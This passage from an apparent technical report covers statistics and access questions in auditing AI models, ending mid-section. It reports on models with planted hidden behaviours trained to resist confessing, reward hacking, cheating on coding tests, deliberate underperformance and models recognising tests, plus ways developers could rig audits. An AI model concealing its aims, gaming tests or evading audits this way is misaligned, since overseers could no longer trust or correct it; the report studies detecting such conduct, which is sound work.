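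Suppose a circuit wins on 15 of 30 inputs. The 90% interval for its win rate is about 35% to 65%, so the circuit fails the reversed test even though it won exactly half the time. If it wins on 144 of 300, the interval is about 43% to 53% and it passes. A circuit that is truly equal to the model needs about 270 inputs to have a 90% chance of passing.

The win rate is also a poor measure of equivalence. A perfect copy of the model never scores higher than the model, so its win rate is 0% unless the auditor counts ties as half a win. A circuit could also win half the time by tiny margins and lose the other half badly. An auditor would do better to bound the average difference in scores, or the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. The zero-failure formula applies to the second option, so 59 random inputs without a disagreement would support a limit of 5%.

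The sufficiency and partial necessity tests already require positive evidence before a circuit can pass. If the test uses 100 random circuits, the circuit must beat at least 96. It can't pass with fewer than 29 random circuits, and with exactly 29 it must beat them all. However, beating random circuits is a much weaker result than matching the model.

### Searching ten thousand features

An auditor who screens 10,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level should expect about 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false alarms.

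The Bonferroni correction splits the 5% risk equally among the tests, as described earlier. Each of the 10,000 features then needs a p-value below 0.000005 to count as a finding, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the average share of reported findings that are false, for example to 10%. In the usual method, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

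*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ *k* × 10% / number of tests

An auditor who tests 10,000 features can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The auditor lists the features from lowest p-value to highest, finds the last one whose p-value is no higher than its rank times 0.00001, and reports that feature and every feature above it in the list. A single finding needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less, but 20 findings can stand if the twentieth p-value is no higher than 0.0002.

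The auditor can also explore one half of the data freely and use the other half to test only the most promising features.

To compare the drawbacks, suppose that 100 of the 10,000 features are linked to deception and each of these has an 80% chance of passing an ordinary test at the 5% level. The table gives the expected number of real and false findings.

| Method | Real | False | Real, with four times the data | False, with four times the data |
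|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80 | 495 | 100 | 495 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 | 85 | 0.05 |
| False-discovery control at 10% | 18 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| Explore one half at the 5% level, confirm on the other with false-discovery control | 5 | 0.5 | 92 | 8 |

Without a correction, 86% of the findings are false. Finding 80 real features takes nearly four times as much data with Bonferroni and a little over twice as much with false-discovery control. When the auditor has a fixed list to test, splitting the data is wasteful because it finds fewer real features than false-discovery control on all of it.

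Splitting is more useful when the auditor thinks of hypotheses while looking at the data, because nobody can count the hypotheses the auditor might have tested. It also helps when confirmation takes much more compute than screening, as with exact patching.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that search for patterns in another model's outputs. Without safeguards, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. The researchers then spent half of the queries on exploration and half on confirmation, and applied false-discovery control based on bets like those in the sequential tests described earlier. This reduced the false share to about the 10% target, but the systems made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the betting version works however the hypotheses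 are related. That would suit model features, which are often correlated, though the loss of true discoveries may differ for internals. The researchers also developed a method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses tested, and it made more true discoveries at the same target.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies false-discovery control directly to an autoencoder's features. It gives each of 512 features a knockoff, an artificial feature that is related to the other features in the same way but has no link to the label, which is whether a film review is positive. A feature counts as a finding only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff for predicting the label. At a target false-discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

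Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a feature can also fail because the test lacked power. The guarantee is also doubtful because the knockoffs assume that activations follow a bell curve, while an autoencoder's features are mostly zero by design. To make the calculation manageable, he kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would leave out most of the rare ones.

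All these corrections protect the developer from false accusations, but they don't protect the public from incorrect acceptance, which a strict correction makes more likely. In the example above, Bonferroni misses 96 of the 100 real features, so finding that no feature passed would be very weak evidence that the model is safe. An auditor should screen leniently, treat the results as leads, and apply a strict correction before reporting that a particular feature is linked to deception.

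### When the probe makes mistakes

A probe's sensitivity is the share of bad cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases it does not flag. If a probe has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 112 of 10,000 transcripts are dishonest, it will flag about 101 dishonest transcripts and about 99 honest ones. That is about 200 flags, or 2% of all transcripts, and only about half of them are correct.

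An auditor sees only the 2% and has to work backwards. The share of flagged transcripts is

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers have used since 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

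The estimate here is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. If the specificity is really 98% rather than 99%, the numerator is zero and false alarms account for every flag. A one-point error in sensitivity would change the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

The correction works badly when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate.

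Very rare problems are also difficult to measure. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, notes that when about one report in a thousand is a true case, even a very good classifier can produce more false positives than true positives. The study therefore applied the correction only within a preselected group of reports, about 78% of which were true cases. An auditor could do the same with flagged transcripts, but would still need a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the preselection missed.

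### Uncertainty about the probe

The auditor doesn't know the probe's sensitivity and specificity exactly, because both are estimates from labelled examples. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, give a formula for the variance that allows for this. Let *r* be the flagged rate among *D* transcripts, *p* the sensitivity measured on *M* known bad cases, *q* the specificity measured on *N* known clean ones, π the corrected rate, and *J* = *p* + *q* − 1. Then

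variance = *r*(1 − *r*)/(*DJ*²) + π²*p*(1 − *p*)/(*MJ*²) + (*r* − *p*)²*q*(1 − *q*)/(*NJ*⁴)

The three terms measure the uncertainty from the audited transcripts, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated specificity. Suppose the auditor ran the probe on 10,000 transcripts and measured its error rates on 100 bad cases and 1,000 clean ones. The terms are then 2.5, 0.1 and 12.2 millionths, which gives a standard error of 0.39 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.9%. An auditor who treated the error rates as exact would report an interval of 0.8% to 1.4%.

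Over 80% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity. Running the probe on a million more transcripts would hardly narrow the interval, but labelling 10,000 clean cases instead of 1,000 would halve its width.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when most of the flags may be false alarms. Cai and colleagues reanalysed an antibody survey from April 2020 in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 volunteers (1.5%) tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The test had given 3 false positives on 371 samples known to be negative. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to just over 0.8%, but most of the confidence intervals they calculated went down to zero, because 371 samples were too few to rule out that all 50 positives were false.

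A simulation is often easier than the formula. The auditor draws a new flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity at random, each with the spread expected from its sample size, and calculates the corrected rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an AI judge that compares reviews of scientific papers, and resamples whole papers because reviews of the same paper are related. But if the probe made no mistakes on the labelled clean cases, every simulated specificity will be 100%. A slower method from Cai and colleagues avoids this by trying many combinations of error rates that fit the data and keeping every true rate that is plausible under at least one of them.

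An auditor who mainly wants to avoid incorrect acceptance can also do without an estimate of specificity. If every flag were correct, the true rate would be the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity, and false alarms can only make the true rate lower than this. Splitting the 5% risk between the two measurements gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the flagged rate and a lower limit of 82% for the sensitivity, so the true rate is at most about 2.8%. This limit is well above 1.9%, but a mistaken estimate of specificity can't make it too low.

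### Measuring error rates on the right cases

These calculations assume that the probe has the same error rates on the audited transcripts as on the labelled ones. If its specificity is 99% on the chats used for testing but 96% on agent runs, which make up 20% of the audited transcripts, the average false-alarm rate is 1.6% instead of 1%, and the corrected rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.45%. If specificity stays at 99% but the probe catches 90% of lies that researchers scripted and only 45% of those the model tells unprompted, the corrected rate rises from 1.1% to 2.3%. The confidence interval doesn't account for either problem, even if the auditor labels more examples.

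The paper on AI reviewers measured the judge's error rates on comparisons that involved AI reviews, then used them to correct comparisons between human reviewers as well. It calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. A probe's error rates are even less likely to carry over from one model to another, because the probe reads activations specific to one model.

The error rates must also apply to the same unit that the audit counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that checks customer-service conversations, measured the share of defect types the judge caught, but the judge flagged single turns. The paper therefore treats its corrected rate as a rough illustration. The mismatch can be large for a probe that checks every word-piece. If the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces, independently of one another, it will flag at least one piece in 63% of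 clean transcripts that are 1,000 pieces long. An auditor who counts flagged transcripts therefore needs error rates for whole transcripts, measured with the same threshold and flagging rule as in the audit.

When the problem is rare, specificity is fairly easy to measure on representative cases. In a random sample of 1,000 audited transcripts, about 990 will be clean, and the auditor can count how many of them the probe flags. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the same sample contains only about 11 bad cases.

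An auditor with enough readers can avoid the assumption by labelling a random sample of the audited transcripts and applying the difference estimator described earlier, which measures the probe's average error on the audited population. For a problem that affects 1% of transcripts, though, a precise answer requires several thousand labels, and the method works only if the readers can recognise a dishonest transcript.

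## When is access to internals worth more than extra queries?

A developer that won't share activations can still offer an auditor more queries, more logs or a longer visit. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether these are a fair substitute, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure how well they compare.

### The dispute over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for giving auditors access to internals. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter and will probably miss a rare trigger phrase, whereas one with gradients can search systematically for input changes that push the model towards a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous ability that the model normally doesn't show. With white-box access, the auditor can also test the model without its surrounding filters to learn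 whether the model itself is safe or a filter is catching its mistakes. A developer that knows what the tests look like can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Developers worry that this much access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.

Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture without its weights. None of these determines how the finished model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce different models, whereas queries give evidence about the actual model. Queries are also easy to standardise. A regulator can repeat the same black-box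 test after a developer changes the architecture, but a probe would need retraining. Cen and Alur also wrote that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, which is harder to defend now that some models recognise tests.

They accept that some audits need more than queries. They advise stating the hypothesis first and then working out what evidence would test it. Casper and colleagues could agree with nearly all of this, since a necessary minimum may still be insufficient.

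Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, disagreed more sharply in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She thinks an auditor should determine whether something is going wrong and engineers should find out where. In her view, an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She uses all the historical data she can get, rather than invented prompts, to see how a system treated real people. If a hospital's algorithm consistently treats Black patients as well as other patients, she doesn't care how it reasons.

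This position is strong for a system with a long record and a harm that shows up in its decisions. With complete records, the auditor examines the whole population of past decisions and has no sampling error. The position is much weaker for an unreleased model, or for a behaviour that has never occurred but that someone could still trigger.

### A grid of access, data and compute

Cen later studied the question experimentally with Goyal and Ho. They simulated an auditor by training a probe to do the audit, then scoring it on cases it hadn't seen. They repeated this for every combination of access level, data and probe size. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone, and each further level added one hidden layer, working back towards the input. They ran each combination 64 times, pairing each of eight random draws of the data or models with each of eight random starting points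 for the probe.

In the fairness task, the probe estimates the gap between a small classifier's average predictions for two groups. The largest possible gap is 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Sampling theory would predict this, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure directly with queries, without access to activations. The plain difference between the groups' rates has a standard error of at most 0.10 with 50 people from each group, and at most 0.01 with 5,000 from each.

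In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The substituted response flips the prediction but has about the same confidence as the original. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

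With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or how much data it had. Averaged over all dataset and probe sizes, the raw output score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these raised the average to about 0.69.

How much the hidden layers help depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the model's confidence, the raw output score was enough for near-perfect detection. The probe also judges each response on its own, whereas an auditor with many queries could ask about similar inputs and look for inconsistent answers. The experiment doesn't test that approach.

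### Catching lies with and without hidden layers

The lie-detection task uses four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city". A separate instruction, which the probe isn't given, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models and all 64 runs.

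| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scores 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data doesn't replace access. Even the 0.90 requires word probabilities, which many black-box auditors don't get. Text alone reaches 0.86.

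The average also depends heavily on one model.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without Qwen, the two averages are 0.910 and 0.905, with the extra transcripts slightly ahead. It seems fairer to say that one hidden layer was worth roughly 2,900 more labelled transcripts, and much more on Qwen. That is still a lot, because labels are expensive, while running about 21,000 transcripts through the four models to record their activations took only 2.4 GPU-hours.

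The comparison is unfair to the auditor without access, though. The probe receives the text only as compressed word counts, so it can't look up whether Bishkek is a city. In this dataset, a lie is a wrong answer from a model that was told to deceive and otherwise answers correctly. Someone with an encyclopedia should therefore catch nearly all of these lies from the text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better with the same resources.

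They then tried the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie: denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question, picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons, and misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probe rates an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie about a third of the time. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

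With full access, the average score on new lies fell slightly with more training data, from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, probably because the probe learned details peculiar to the lies it was trained on. More access sometimes lowered scores too. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did better with word probabilities alone (0.57 and 0.56) than with every hidden layer.

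Access to internals still helped auditors detect unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues give results with text alone and with full access for eight combinations of model and lie type, excluding a subset they scored separately. The average across these was 0.54 with text alone and 0.68 with full access. Neither detector was good enough to support a claim that a model is honest.

### What the grid leaves out

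The lie-detection figures above are means over the 64 runs. The fairness figures come from contour plots, which show only the best of the 64, chosen by its score on the test set. For Mistral, with text alone, 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, the best run scored 0.81 and the mean was 0.78. An auditor has only one run and can't tell whether it was lucky, so the means are the better guide.

"Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, which never exceeds 200,000 parameters per layer of access. A plain logistic regression did about as well as the best probes in almost every case. The finding that compute matters little for catching lies is about probes, and the study doesn't cover activation patching or sparse autoencoders, where compute is the main constraint.

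"Data" also means something different in each task. In the fairness task, it is the number of queries to the model under audit. In the manipulation task, it is the number of queries to each of the roughly 1,050 other models used to train the probe, and in the lies task, it is the number of labelled transcripts. So in the last two tasks, the trade-off is between access and the examples used to build the instrument. Once the instrument is built, the auditor still has to sample 59 or 299 inputs.

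The fairness and manipulation tasks use classifiers with five inputs, and the lies come from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves may not hold for other tasks, and that the results for large models on a wider range of audits are still unknown.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) studies this case using 56 purpose-built versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

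The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of implanting it with two levels of training against confessing. They implanted the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. The milder training then taught the model to copy evasive replies, and the stronger training also penalised confessions.

The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool.

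| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches of prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to internals. In each, a second AI writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and sends them all at once. Without the second AI, the agent gained nothing from the same methods, partly because it rarely used them. The agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

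The five white-box tools (sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, a model that describes activations in words, and two forms of steering) had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training. With the same concealment training, they made almost no difference on models taught from conversations. After the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

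One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with the model that describes activations and in 15 with raw text completion in batches. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Asking the model to write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

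Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can turn up good evidence without helping the agent. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

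This is good evidence that varied queries can beat internals, but the comparison was uneven. Three of the white-box tools could report only on the same 50 generic prompts, while the batch tools could write prompts to test the agent's current suspicion. The sparse autoencoder also came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for something the later training added. An auditor relying on queries would also need to ask for the ability to send raw text and begin the model's reply, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow.

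### Why 896 runs are not 896 observations

Each success rate in AuditBench comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models. If these runs were independent, the 58.0% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But runs on the same model share its hidden behaviour and training, so they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, with chat alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

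The design effect, described earlier for tokens from the same prompt, also applies to runs on the same model. If those runs had a correlation of 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10. The 896 runs would then be equivalent to about 90 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 10 points. Even a thousand runs per model would be equivalent to only about 93 independent runs in total. If the auditor wants to know how a tool would do on new behaviours, the sample size is 14, the number of behaviours tested.

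The comparison between tools is more reliable, because every tool is tested on the same models. An analyst can calculate the difference between two tools for each behaviour and treat the 14 differences as the data. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the mean is then 8 points, and the best tool's lead of 22.5 points has a 95% interval of about 5 to 40 points. That interval excludes zero, but an effect of 3 or 4 points from a single tool could easily be chance.

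*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) applies this correction for dependent runs to real data. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times through queries alone. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Their 95% interval is 80% to 99%, which is what 24 independent runs would give. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have raised the lower end to 88%. Goyal and colleagues made a similar correction for their 64 runs, and without it their intervals for lie detection would have been about half as wide.

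### Human teams and natural behaviour

The best-known result in favour of access to internals comes from a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, and that the team that could only query the model failed.

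The game shows that people can find a hidden objective with this kind of access. It can't show how much the access helped, because only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team without access was the one that failed. The game also can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information. An auditor who could read the training data might find the problem without looking at any activations.

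Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which deception probes that used internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in the activations, because narrow training leaves clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked at behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

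They then showed another AI a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some cases the predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three led to better predictions than the transcript alone, for either Gemma or a smaller Qwen model. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit changed, but for one of the describing tools, it stated that the thing caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

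The test excluded activation patching because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment. An auditor can run the experiment directly, deleting a phrase from the prompt and collecting 30 new replies to learn whether the phrase causes a behaviour. This gives far more convincing evidence than anything these tools produced.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives its auditing agent 15 turns to find a planted bias in a model for medical settings. Each reading from an interpretability tool uses two turns, leaving fewer for queries. Success depended heavily on which bias was planted, with racial bias the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. Black-box audits did best on models whose outputs often stated the bias (a correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar when the agent had interpretability tools, so access to internals doesn't seem to have compensated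 when outputs rarely stated the bias.

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small neural networks. Its description of each network explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Those networks have 25 inputs, so queries can cover them well, and the runs with weights included no planted flaws.

Sheshadri and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues all audited open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none audited a closed frontier model. A more capable model might hide its aims better in its text, which would favour access to internals, but its activations might also be harder to read.

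### Putting a price on access

An auditor should prefer extra queries when the claim is about outputs and the auditor can produce the relevant inputs, as with a fairness gap or the effect of a phrase. Internals are worth more when the outputs don't contain the answer, as when a developer replaces the model's response with a plausible one. They may also be the only practical way to look for a behaviour whose trigger nobody can guess, though AuditBench suggests trying a few hundred varied prompts first.

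For the many audits that fall between these cases, the two-phase formula from earlier shows roughly how much access is worth. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model lies, and careful human labels are expensive but an automatic score for every transcript costs almost nothing. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the score and the labels. If *r* is 0.6 for a score based on the text alone and 0.8 for a probe on a hidden layer, the variances are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. An auditor with the probe would then get the same precision from 1,000 labels as from about 1,780 with the text score, so access saves about 780 labels in this example.

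Access to internals can also have negative value. If the probe's correlation falls to 0.5 because the lies in the logs differ from those it was trained on, the text reader is the better choice. The auditor can check this on the same random labeled sample, provided the developer allows both the probe and the text reader to score it.

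## What if the developer or the model shapes what the auditor sees?

A confidence bound is valid only if an item's result doesn't depend on whether the auditor draws it. Suppose a model fails on 10% of inputs. A random sample of 59 would contain about six failures, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none. But if the developer sees the list of 59 beforehand, it can add a filter for the failing cases, and the model will always pass. The auditor would still calculate an upper bound of just under 5%, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

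The bound is also useless if the developer supplies one model for inspection and serves another to the public. Finding no failures in one set of weights puts no statistical limit on the failure rate of a different set, even one fine-tuned from the first a week later.

An incomplete list does more limited damage, if the auditor can measure the gap. Sampling the log can't reveal what was left out of it, as the PCAOB warns accountants about a company's books. Billing records are a reasonable check, since customers hold copies of their own invoices. If they show that some conversations are missing from the logs, the auditor can assume that every missing one was a failure:

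bound for all conversations = (1 − missing share) × bound for the log + missing share

With 299 clean results and 1% of conversations missing, the bound is about 2% instead of 1%. Testing ten times as many conversations would lower it only to 1.1%, because the bound can never fall below the missing share.

### Ten-sided dice

Election officials have a good safeguard against tampering with a sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count, and continue until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest probability that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. Under Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), it can be at most 5% for statewide contests when officials compare individual ballots with the machine's records. The order of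 the steps is the important part:

1. Each county keeps a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and where it is stored. The county must maintain this list independently of the voting system, seal the ballot containers and document who handles them.
2. On the tenth day after the election, the county checks that the number of machine records matches the manifest. It then uploads both files with their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes it.
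3. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at an open meeting to produce a number of at least 20 digits, called the seed.
4. A public program turns the seed into a list of ballots to check. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can reproduce the list.

A county that knew the seed on the ninth day could choose to falsify records that it knew nobody would check. If it could still edit its files after the thirteenth day, it could correct any falsified records that the draw had selected. Washington State uses the same order, with manifests due on the sixth day and the dice rolled on the seventh, according to *Washington Administrative Code 434-261-116*.

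### Committing to a model

A developer can commit to its records in the same way, by publishing their hashes before anyone draws the seed.

| Record | What the developer hashes | What the auditor does after the draw | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weight files, system prompt and settings | Checks that the files under test have the same hashes | The public may be using another model |
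| Logs | Each conversation, then all the hashes together | Opens the drawn conversations | The log may be incomplete or false |
| Activations | Usually nothing | Recomputes them from the committed weights and the drawn conversations | The developer may have altered the weights or logs before committing |

For the logs, the developer can hash each conversation, then combine the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains. A million conversations take 20 rounds. The developer can later prove that a conversation was in the log by revealing it and 20 hashes, which keeps the rest of the log private. The developer should add a secret random number to each conversation before hashing it, or someone could guess a short conversation and check the guess against its hash.

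Saving activations is rarely worthwhile. For a model the size of Chinchilla, the outputs of all 80 layers on a 1,024-token conversation take up about 1.3 gigabytes, so a million conversations would need 1.3 petabytes. Recomputing them for 400 sampled conversations takes the single chip under three minutes. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so comparisons between recomputed and saved activations need a small tolerance.

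A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since the developer published its hash, but not that the file was complete or accurate to begin with. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud detector that records its predictions on a blockchain. The paper acknowledges that the permanent record doesn't guarantee the predictions were computed honestly, and that attaching the registered model's hash to each answer doesn't stop a compromised server from running a different model.

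*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes obtaining more independent records from devices on the developer's network cables, which would capture evidence of what its computers run. The verifier would receive only signed hashes, and could later require the developer to open a random subset inside a secure environment. This would make it much harder for the developer to omit records, but someone has to make sure that the devices cover every cable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes the same design, therefore treats guards and physical inspection as prerequisites.

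Auditors also have difficulty confirming that the public is using the committed model. Special hardware can certify which model produced an answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered this through its interface for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an auditor with access to a developer employee's account could watch for changes in the model's responses over time. An auditor could also send the same random prompts to the public service and the committed weights, and compare the answers. The auditor should do this from ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could route a known auditor to a different model. The manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues showed that a careful substitution can still be difficult to spot.

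### Running the analysis in an enclave

Confidential computing could let an auditor analyse weights that the developer won't hand over. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The enclave also produces an attestation, a report containing hashes of the software it is running. The chip signs this report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. After the developer and the auditor have both checked the report, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test prompts.

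*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of this method to test a proprietary model of this class on a private benchmark. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, using prompts that no model had processed before. The auditing institute AVERI graded the answers, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the prompts secret stops the developer from training its model to pass the test.

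*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes this as a big advance over a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2 and a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 Nvidia post, put the extra compute below 5%. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

An auditor who uses an enclave still has to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider won't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was also closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The set-up seems well suited to preventing accidental leaks of the prompts, but it offers weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that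 enclaves are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

The parties also have to agree on what may leave the enclave. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a system in which the auditor writes the analysis code using a mock version of the developer's data, the developer approves the code, and the auditor receives only the approved answer. A sampling audit needs to release very little information. The number of failures among 299 inputs has 300 possible values, so it reveals at most just over 8 bits, whereas the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes.

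A developer that must approve analyses can block those it expects to go badly. The developer and the auditor should therefore both approve the code before anyone draws the seed, and the code should release the result automatically.

### Reading activations securely

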